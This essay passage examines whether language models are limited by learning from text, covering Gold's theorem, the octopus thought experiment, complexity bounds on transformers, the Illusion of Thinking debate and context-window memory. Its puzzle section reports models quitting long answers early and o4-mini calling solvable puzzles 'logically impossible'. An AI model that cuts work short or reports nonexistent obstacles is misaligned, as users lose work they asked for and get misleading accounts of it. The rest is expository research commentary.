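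The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to reconcile with a cap at human level. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It is equivalent to a very tight limit on how far the count of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed it the next day.

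It is hard to say how much of the proof is Claude's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier case and moving to one in which a pair of ideas looked likely to combine. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. That sounds like connecting ideas, with a good deal of grinding, but it is hard to check because there is no human-readable version of the proof. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) quotes a description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". An earlier episode gives a better idea of what Claude does with less guidance. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude, asked to settle the hypothesis, had failed but produced a new result about the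 zeta function, which is central to the problem. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

These results show that systems that began with human text are not capped at human level, at least in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about learning from text alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models by reinforcement learning, the Riemann proof depended on a proof checker, and a very good mathematician directed the work. Finding out what pretraining contributed would require testing the same network on the same problems before its reinforcement learning, with the same tools and computing time.

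Mathematics is also the subject where a model can most easily learn from something other than human text. A proof checker needs no laboratory or information about the world, because the axioms and rules determine whether a proof is valid. A model can therefore attempt millions of proofs and learn from each attempt. In medicine, the equivalent of a proof checker is often a trial on patients that takes years, and a model that works only from case histories cannot run one.

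## What can never be recovered from text alone?

The imitation argument fails because a model can do more with human text than the people who wrote it could. Another argument for a limit is that text leaves information out. If people would write exactly the same words in two different situations, no model, however large or well designed, can tell from those words which situation they were in. Several theorems formalize this idea. Their proofs are sound, but they rule out less than people often assume.

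### Learning a grammar from examples

The oldest of these results is about grammar. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner can work out a language by hearing only correct sentences, without ever finding out which sentences are wrong.

A family of toy languages has only one word, "ha". Language 1 contains only the sentence "ha", language 2 adds "ha ha", language 3 adds "ha ha ha", and so on. Language ∞ contains every string of ha's. An opponent secretly picks one of these languages and recites its sentences in any order, with any number of repeats, as long as each sentence eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after every sentence and wins if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

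No strategy wins every time. The opponent recites only "ha" until the learner guesses language 1, then adds "ha ha" until the learner guesses language 2, and so on. If the learner keeps following, the opponent ends up reciting all of language ∞ while the learner never settles on an answer. If the learner jumps to language ∞ at some point, the opponent stops adding sentences and repeats the old ones forever, so the right answer is a finite language.

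Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, describes how people have misread Gold's theorem. The result doesn't depend on how complicated a grammar is, as the ha languages show, and it covers every possible learner, including those with unlimited memory or a preference for simple grammars. The weak point is its definition of success, which requires the learner to get the language exactly right however perversely an opponent orders the sentences, while a child only has to end up with something close to the local language after growing up in a normal home. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no problems for people who use calculators.

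Real speakers, unlike opponents, say some things often and others rarely, so never hearing something is also evidence. A learner who has heard a million bursts of laughter, none longer than two ha's, has good reason to settle on language 2. In *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010) prove a general result for sentences that are independent random draws from a fixed probability distribution. If some computer program could calculate the probabilities, then a procedure exists that has no built-in knowledge of grammar and, with probability 1, eventually settles on the exact distribution. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many sentences this takes, and they point out that real sentences aren't independent, since each one in a conversation depends on the ones before.

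Their method finds evidence for a rule in the sentences a learner hears. English speakers can shorten "going to" in "I'm gonna leave" but not in "I'm gonna the store", and adults rarely correct children who get this wrong. The learner prefers the grammar with the shortest total description, which is the length of the rules plus the length of everything heard so far, where an item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose a loose grammar gives "gonna" a probability of one half before a place. Each "going to the store" then takes 1 bit more to encode than it would under a stricter grammar. If the stricter rule takes 30 bits to write down, the totals are equal after 30 such sentences, and the stricter grammar has the shorter total after that. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) explains that this keeps the learner from adopting a grammar that permits too much.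 Hsu and colleagues estimate how much exposure a learner would need for 17 disputed rules of English. Some would take a few years and others longer than a human life, which is much less of a problem for a model that trains on trillions of tokens.

Pretraining is probabilistic learning of this kind, so Gold's theorem doesn't limit it. A model also doesn't need to identify a language to write it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's opponent but requires the learner only to produce new, valid sentences. It proves that for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, some procedure eventually stops making mistakes. However, *Language Generation* (2025) proves that some finite families of languages require exponentially many examples.

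Extra marks in the text help too. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) label each point in a string with one of a few "colours", as a rough model of comments in code or worked steps in a proof. For an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours are enough to overcome Gold's opponent for any list of languages. The colouring must be chosen to suit the list, so the result doesn't guarantee that ordinary comments would help in the same way. Still, the result fits with the small network that learned multiplication only when its training text included worked steps.

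All of these results concern which strings of words are correct. A learner could master that without knowing what a single word refers to.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker is trying to communicate with it, which involves something outside language. They argue that a learner who sees only the expressions can't learn the link.

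"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment about a very intelligent octopus. Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable and, without knowing any English, becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and pretends to be B. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It writes back something like "Cool idea, great job!" Later, A is chased by a bear and asks for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

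The octopus certainly couldn't pick out a rope from a pile of objects, but it might have been able to help with the bear if it had read some of the many things people have written about sticks and bears. Bender and Koller argue that more text would make no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But the chess models trained on Lichess games suggest that memorising isn't the only way to learn from text. They never saw a board, yet they played whole games at a respectable level, which they could hardly have done by remembering old positions. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the list of moves so far determines where every piece is. The main question is how often ordinary text determines the state of the world that completely.

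When Bender and Koller described the bear emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do much better, but they have learned from more than text. Bender and Koller accept that a learner can pick up meaning from data that pairs text with pictures or with signs of whether communication succeeded.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence from children. In one experiment, infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds in short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is weak support for a limit on learning from text, because television supplies pictures as well as words and the infants still didn't learn from it. They seem to have needed a person to interact with, which may not be true of learning in general.

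The argument has a gap that matters for programming. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and asking it to run a program. They say it must fail, because code alone doesn't show what a computer does with it. But code on GitHub includes *unit tests*, short pieces of code that check whether other code gives the right result. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

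### When are assertions enough?

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examine how much assertions can teach a learner about meaning. A programmer who sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3 gives readers a clue about what the first line does, since programmers mostly assert things that are true. In the paper's more general model, an *assertion* shows the learner whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner can request any assertion it wants, which is more help than real text would give. To *emulate* the language, it must represent expressions so that comparing two representations always shows whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

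A learner can correctly sort every expression in a language by value, without seeing what the expressions refer to, when each expression has the same value wherever it appears. In arithmetic, for example, 2 + 6 is always 8. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the order becomes the expression's representation. "2 + 6" and "8" get the same number because the search stops at the same string for both, even though the learner has never seen eight of anything.

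Emulating meaning from text can become impossible when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct programs that check whether a number n is less than M. Each program states its own n, but none states M, which is the same in all of them and may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000, and the answer is always "yes, n is less than M". M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The learner has the same evidence in both cases, so it forms the same representation, which must be wrong in one of them for larger values of n. Asking about more values doesn't help, because M could still be just above the largest one. No algorithm can avoid this, so emulation is *uncomputable* here. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, because anyone who knew it could easily work out the result of every program.

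Gold's opponent uses much the same trick, since a finite number of examples can't distinguish a very high limit from no limit. The trick depends on the numbers being unbounded. If n never went above a million, the learner could find M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. The learner must also stop asking before it knows which n it will face, when one more question after that would give the answer. Merrill and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover natural languages, which they expect to be harder, and that their definition doesn't allow for occasional mistakes. A person who had only the same assertions would have the same problem.

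### How much can one sentence convey?

Cheng and Cotterell allow for mistakes, which makes their limit something one can measure. A speaker has a meaning M in mind, in a context C, and produces an utterance U. The context is everything apart from the utterance, including who is speaking, what they can see and what they have already said. They measure uncertainty as *entropy*, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning after hearing only the words splits into two parts:

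H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U).

The first part is what would stay unclear even to someone who knew the context. It is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second part, called conditional mutual information, is what the context reveals beyond the words, such as where "there" is in "I'll be there at six".

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a limit on guessing. A guess is either right or wrong, and if it is wrong, the true meaning is one of the others. If there are |M| possible meanings and a guess is right with probability p, the uncertainty can't be larger than H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(|M| − 1), where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. Rearranging gives the bound:

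p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1).

Suppose there are eight equally likely meanings and the utterance rules out four of them. The listener's uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, and the best possible guess is right 25% of the time. With eight meanings and 2 bits of remaining uncertainty, the bound gives a maximum of about 63%. It is loose here because it depends only on those two numbers. Two bits of uncertainty could also mean that one meaning has a 63% chance and the other seven share the rest equally, in which case the best guess would reach the bound.

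### The experiments

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the bound on artificial languages in which they controlled how much each utterance revealed. They then tested it on Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun when it is obvious from the situation, so "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" They used 904,996 lines of television subtitles, each with one pronoun that was either spoken or, in about 20% of cases, dropped. A simple baseline that gave the pronoun when it was present and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time, while the calculated ceiling was about 94%. They also trained small networks to predict the pronoun from the internal activity of six language models, and these networks did little better than the baseline.

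These percentages look high because about 80% of the lines contain the answer. On lines with a dropped pronoun, the baseline is right only about a quarter of the time, and the ceiling is about 70%. The ceiling also seems to come from a simplified picture of the sentences. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible forms, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for a missing pronoun, and leave out the other words. Those words can hint at who is meant, so a very good reader might do better than 94%, though the six models evidently found few such hints.

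In the other experiment, a speaker and a listener saw the same three colour chips, and the speaker described one of them, for example as "darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener picked the right chip. The networks had to estimate the colour from the description alone. A guess counted as right if it was within 0.2 of the true colour in a space whose three dimensions each ran from 0 to 1. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and no model reached it. The descriptions were too varied to calculate directly how much uncertainty they left about the colour, so Cheng and Cotterell estimated it with a classifier that used the language models' own representations. If those representations miss something in the words, the true ceiling is higher than 70%.

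The researchers tested models with only 2 to 14 billion weights because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. They think leading models might get closer to the ceiling. Because the theorem is proved, no model could exceed a correctly calculated ceiling, so the experiments mainly show how far below it the tested models fall.

### Who faces this limit?

Three of the six models had also learned from images, which made little difference. That makes sense, because the missing information was about a particular scene, such as who was sitting across the table, and earlier experience with tables would not supply it. The bound applies to anyone who has to interpret an utterance without its context, whatever they learned from. Even a robot that had spent years walking around would face it if it received only the subtitle. The bound therefore gives little support to the claim that learning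 from text in particular has a ceiling.

People, like models, can't always tell what a remark means from its text alone. Someone who finds the line "Have chewing gum?" on a scrap of paper can't tell who was supposed to have the gum. People interpret such remarks better than models do when they are in the room, but that advantage comes from what they can see and remember, and it may not mean they think better. A test of whether people are better interpreters would have to give both the same information.

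Models often have part of the context, such as the rest of a document or the conversation so far. In the example with eight meanings, if an earlier message rules out two of the four that are left, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the best guess is right half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Cheng and Cotterell's bound covers a single message in one direction, and they leave richer contexts to future work. The bound also doesn't cover clarifying questions, which people usually ask when a message is unclear. A chatbot can ask them too, for example by replying "Where?" to "I'll be there at six."

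The theorem doesn't concern reasoning either. A well-written mathematics problem leaves almost no doubt about what it means, and all the difficulty lies in working out the answer. The bound can help explain why a model misjudges what a user wanted from a short request, a problem that more context should reduce, but not why it draws a wrong conclusion from facts that are all stated in the text.

### What text tends to leave out

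A broader version of the argument is that text as a whole reports some things badly. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that text underreports three kinds of information: exact physical quantities such as speeds, distances and forces; events that happen at the same time; and what an experience is like for the person having it. They think text records causes, the order of events, people's intentions and social norms much better. The list is a hypothesis, as they don't measure how often text contains any of these.

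The first item is the most convincing. Engineering tables are full of exact forces, but hardly anyone writes down how hard to grip an egg or how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. People learn these things by handling eggs and cups. This fits the gap in physical skill, but a model may be able to work out some unwritten quantities from physics, so the fact that something is rarely written down doesn't necessarily mean it is impossible to learn from text.

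Simultaneous events are a weaker example of what text can't convey. Although sentences come one after another, a timetable, an orchestral score or a timestamped computer log describes things happening in parallel. People could record more of these events in text if they had a reason to.

Private experience is a limit for everyone, because a camera doesn't record what pain feels like and nobody has direct access to another person's pain. How much words alone can teach about seeing is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied in models and in people born blind.

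Alaswad and colleagues also argue that many different situations can produce the same description, so more text alone may not be enough to recover the situation. But their own experiment shows how much a description can contain. They invented a two-player game, described its rules in plain language and had a language model turn the description into a working simulator. A simple learning program practised in the simulator for 30,000 games, then played against three chatbots. It won 79% of the games and the chatbots won 11%, with invalid moves accounting for the rest. The chatbots, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old and had no practice. They lost track of the running total and referred to parts of the board that no longer existed, although the prompt gave them all the rules and the current board on every turn.

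## Are there reasoning problems a language model cannot compute?

Missing information can't explain why the chatbots lost track of the game Alaswad and colleagues invented, since the prompt contained everything they needed. Another possible cause is that a network can't do enough computation before it has to answer. Exact results from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time, memory or circuitry they need, show that there are limits on what a model can compute if it answers at once, and that most of those limits disappear if it can write out its working.

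### A fixed number of steps per token

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions (this is *attention*), and a small network then computes something new from it. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a longer question adds more parallel computation, because each extra token adds a position, but it doesn't add more sequential steps.

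The theoretical counterpart is *TC⁰*, the class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. A circuit's *depth* is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. The number of gates may grow, but only polynomially. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes TC⁰ as the usual rough model of a neural network.

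TC⁰ includes many problems, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers, but some problems that look easy seem to lie outside it. One example, from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, such as flights between airports. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that almost every known result puts transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

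### Five cups and a ball

Suppose there are five cups with a ball under cup 3, and a text lists four swaps: 1 with 3, 2 with 5, 1 with 4, and 4 with 5. The ball moves to cup 1, stays there during the second swap, then moves to cup 4 and finally to cup 5. The steps are easy, but each depends on the one before, so following the ball through n swaps takes n steps in a row.

A model that has to answer in one pass may have fewer layers than there are swaps. It could still save steps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, since the joint effect of two swaps on the five cups doesn't depend on where the ball is. The next layer could combine those pairs into fours, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough sequence of swaps would still need more rounds than the model has layers.

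Problems that circuits can solve with this slowly growing depth form the class *NC¹*. In 1986, David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five items is as hard as anything in NC¹, so a fixed-depth circuit could do it only if such circuits could do everything in NC¹. (Five is the smallest number for which this holds. With four cups or fewer, there are known shortcuts.)

The problem becomes easy if the model writes its intermediate results as it goes, such as "cup 1, cup 1, cup 4, cup 5". Each new entry then depends only on the previous entry and one swap, which a few layers can look up and combine.

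Li, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*) trained small transformers on lists of rearrangements of five items. In most cases, the networks that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five options. The networks that wrote out the intermediate arrangements could solve the task.

Worked steps also give a network more to learn from, so the researchers included a control. They trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without feeding the predictions back in as input. These networks did better than those trained on the answers alone, but on problems that need many steps in a row, networks that wrote the steps down always did better still. Li and colleagues also explain an earlier finding that a model prompted to write only a row of dots, as long as its reasoning would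 have been, does no better than one that answers immediately. Extra tokens help because they carry a result that the next pass can use, which dots do not.

### How far writing extends the limit

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In their construction, the transformer writes one token for each gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the question or from earlier tokens, and the rest of the network computes the gate's output. Merrill and Sabharwal show how what a transformer can compute depends on the length of its chain of thought.

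| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ only |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with a working memory of about log n bits |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

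A very short chain of thought adds little because a circuit can do without it. Ten written bits have only 1,024 possible values, so a circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one.

These proofs use idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text, while Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Still, the limit on answering in one pass is architectural in the sense used here, because it disappears when the model may write before it answers, as the leading models now do, and more training text wouldn't have removed it. People need intermediate steps too, since someone who sees a long list of swaps and must name the cup at once can only guess.

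Problems beyond P are hard for people as well as language models. One example, from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, which nobody knows how to do much faster than by trying every group of 300.

There are problems that no computer can solve. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop to show that any language model must answer infinitely many such questions wrongly. The same is true of every other computer program. Their proof requires a yes or no each time, so it doesn't cover a model that can reply that it doesn't know. Another of their theorems constructs a set of questions on which every model in a list fails, by defining the right answer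 to question i as something other than model i's answer. These results don't distinguish models from people unless human thought does something that no computer can.

### Has anyone proved the assumption?

The claim that no fixed-depth transformer can follow the five cups in one pass depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. Complexity theorists widely believe they are, but this was unproved when Li and colleagues published their paper and appears to remain so.

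AI systems settled many related questions in the autumn of 2026, but a proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ isn't among the results that two complexity blogs highlight. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI published solutions to 372 open problems in October, none of which brought an answer to whether P equals NP any closer. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, while Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle that question soon. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

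Beliefs of this kind can turn out to be wrong. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. Many other hardness results depended on it, but OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof (Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)).

Real models would have a limit even if TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be the same. They store numbers with a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. Li and colleagues show that such a network, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in *AC⁰*, a smaller class without the majority gate. Mathematicians have proved, without any unproved assumption, that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s and can't solve the five-cups problem.

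These results all concern inputs that grow without limit, though, and they don't give a length at which a particular model fails. In theory, a network with 50 layers could follow 2^50 cup swaps, or about a quadrillion, by combining them in pairs, one round per layer. So the theorem is probably not why a real model loses track of the ball after a few dozen swaps.

### Do errors pile up?

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that writing step by step is itself the problem. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off the path to a correct one. If these errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

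P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 500 tokens are all right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. On this view, longer reasoning makes an error more likely, and the remedy is a different design.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout and that no error can ever be undone. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each later step. In the long run, the share of time it spends on track, g, settles where the flow off the track equals the flow back onto it:

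g × e = (1 − g) × r, so g = r / (r + e).

If e is 1% and r is 20%, g is about 95% and stays there however long the text gets. Reasoning that ends in a short answer can work like this, because a wrong turn does no harm if the model abandons it later. But when the answer is a list of moves that must all be legal, the model can't recover from an illegal move in the list.

The 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof illustrate how much correction matters. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and nothing caught the errors, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects a faulty step, so the model can try again. This is a reason to give models ways to check their work, which changes the system around the model but still lets it write token by token.

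### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, seemed to be evidence of a more basic limit. It tested language models on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger, using a simulator to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

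The researchers tested reasoning models of the time, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 times at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, versions of the models without long reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed with eight or more, and eight disks take 255 moves. It failed on River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy fell to nearly zero, the models wrote less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Even with the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size.

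*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the test. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 13 disks or so no longer fits into 64,000 tokens. Some models chose to stop early, with remarks like "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, though there were too few trials for firm conclusions.

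Including impossible puzzles was a mistake, but these objections don't explain the whole collapse. Listing the Tower of Hanoi moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the token limit. River Crossing with three pairs has a solution, so impossibility can't explain failures there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, although it had got through more than 100 moves with ten, which looks more like losing track of the moves than choosing to stop. The short program is a textbook exercise, so a model that writes it may just be remembering it.

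Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, suggest that the collapse may be the result of accumulating errors. With 13 disks, a model that gets 99.99% of moves right has only a 44% chance of completing all 8,191. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results on smaller puzzles. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks in 24 of 25 tries, a constant rate would predict about 71% success with eight disks, but the actual figure was close to zero. The error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle. It also differed greatly between puzzles, as the failure at 11 moves shows. The assumption that errors are independent therefore fails in two ways, because a model can undo errors and because errors tend to cluster where a problem is too hard for it.

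The models' reasoning supports the same conclusion. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution after trying wrong ones, but on the largest it often settled on an early wrong answer and used up its remaining tokens. In the formula above, r depends on the difficulty of the problem and can drop to almost zero.

Khan and colleagues mainly object that the models had no tools. Without them, OpenAI's o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes concluded that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible". When it could write and run Python code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it found the error by simulating the plan and switched to another method. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, had the same tool but gave a wrong solution without detecting the error. There are only a few of these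 demonstrations, but they fit the missing-part explanation well, because a Python interpreter adds memory and exact execution but no facts about rivers or boats. The difference between the two models also shows that a tool only helps a model that uses it to check its work.

Another partial explanation, from Shojaee and colleagues, is that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had little chance to learn them. Khan and colleagues also object that the study had no human baseline. Someone who had to write out 255 moves without pegs to look at would probably make mistakes too.

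By late 2026, OpenAI's newer systems were producing proofs many pages long, some of them checked line by line in Lean, although they solved under 10% of the open problems they attempted in the October release, as Computational Complexity notes. Proofs of that length are hard to reconcile with a general collapse at 11 or 255 steps. They don't show how well a current model would write out a thousand Hanoi moves without tools, which is the narrower skill the Apple team measured.

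### Is learning human-like thought intractable?

The arguments so far concern what a finished model can compute. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that the obstacle is learning. They imagine an engineer who can collect flawless examples of how people respond to situations. The engineer needs a method that finds, in a reasonable time, a program of limited size whose responses match people's even slightly better than chance. They claim that no such method exists, whatever the design of the program. If they are right, there is a principled limit on what can be learned in practice, though it would apply to any kind of data, including video or a robot's experience.

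Their proof shows that such a method would also solve an NP-hard problem. The problem is to tell, from pairs of inputs and outputs, whether some short program produces all the outputs or no short program can predict them better than chance. Someone with the engineer's method could run it on the pairs and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat chance, that would show that a short program produces the outputs. Because the problem is NP-hard, a fast solution would also give fast solutions to thousands of others that computer scientists believe have none. That belief is unproved, like the assumption about the five cups.

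In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The hard problem allows any distribution of pairs, including ones built to hide their pattern, whereas human behaviour is one particular distribution and may be much easier to learn. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for how any real learning system favours some patterns over others.

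The reply seems right, because a problem can be hard in general but manageable in the cases that come up. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. Gold's theorem has a similar weakness, since it assumes a hostile opponent chooses the order of the examples. The intractability argument still shows that no efficient method can learn everything. Whether a network can learn human thought therefore depends on how well its built-in preferences suit the task, which a proof about learners in general can't settle.

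### What a design can represent and what training finds

A theorem that a transformer can solve some problem shows that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues and Merrill and Sabharwal derived such weights, but training starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually, and it may never arrive at anything similar. For example, multiplication lies inside TC⁰, so the complexity results give no reason why a fixed-depth network should fail at it, yet Bai and colleagues' small network failed until they changed the training.

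"A language model can't do this" can mean that no setting of the weights would work, or that training so far hasn't produced the right weights. The first has to be proved, and if it is true, more training is pointless. The second can only be shown by experiment, and a different training method might change it. For a model that can write out its reasoning, the proofs leave very little that an ordinary computer could do and the model could not, so claims about what it will never do are mostly predictions about training. Those predictions may still be right. For instance, training might stop building more complicated procedures inside a network beyond some size, and no one has proved that it will find every useful procedure.

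The theorems also assume that the model can write as much as it needs and look back at all of it. In practice, the context window fills up, and a note about where the ball is then helps only if something outside the window stores it and returns it when the model needs it.

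## How much of the gap is missing memory?

What a model loses when its context window fills depends on the harness. In 2026, researchers showed how much this can matter by running the same weights on the same small puzzle games and changing only what the model could look back at.

### Working memory and the context window

People can keep only a few items in mind at once. George Miller estimated about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later argued that the number is closer to four. But an item can be a whole pattern, so the digits 1 9 1 4 1 9 4 5 are eight items to a small child and only two to someone who sees the years 1914 and 1945. Items fade within seconds unless the person rehearses them, but the gist often passes into long-term memory without effort.

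A context window does almost the opposite, keeping every token exactly, whether or not it matters, until it runs out of room. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PRO-LONG* that a long context is expensive to process and that models tend to do worse as it grows, which researchers call *context rot*. Windows can also fill quickly. In the games discussed here, each screen is a grid of 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and takes about one token per cell, so a window of 175,000 tokens holds about 42 screens. A person who has made 42 moves remembers almost none of those cells but can often tell you what the buttons do.

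When the window is full, the simplest remedy is *truncation*, in which the harness drops the oldest text. If a player learns on move 5 that a certain key opens doors, and the next door appears on move 60, truncation will have removed the evidence by then. *Compaction* replaces the old text with a summary. The rule about doors survives if the summary includes it, so whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later. Fox and colleagues describe a trade-off in which keeping more text makes the relevant detail harder to find, while keeping less may discard a detail that later turns out to matter.

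A harness can also discard information long before the context window is full. Leading models write hidden reasoning before they reply, and some harnesses delete it after each reply, so the model can later see what it did but not why.

### The ARC tests

The games belong to ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not as skill at any particular task. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

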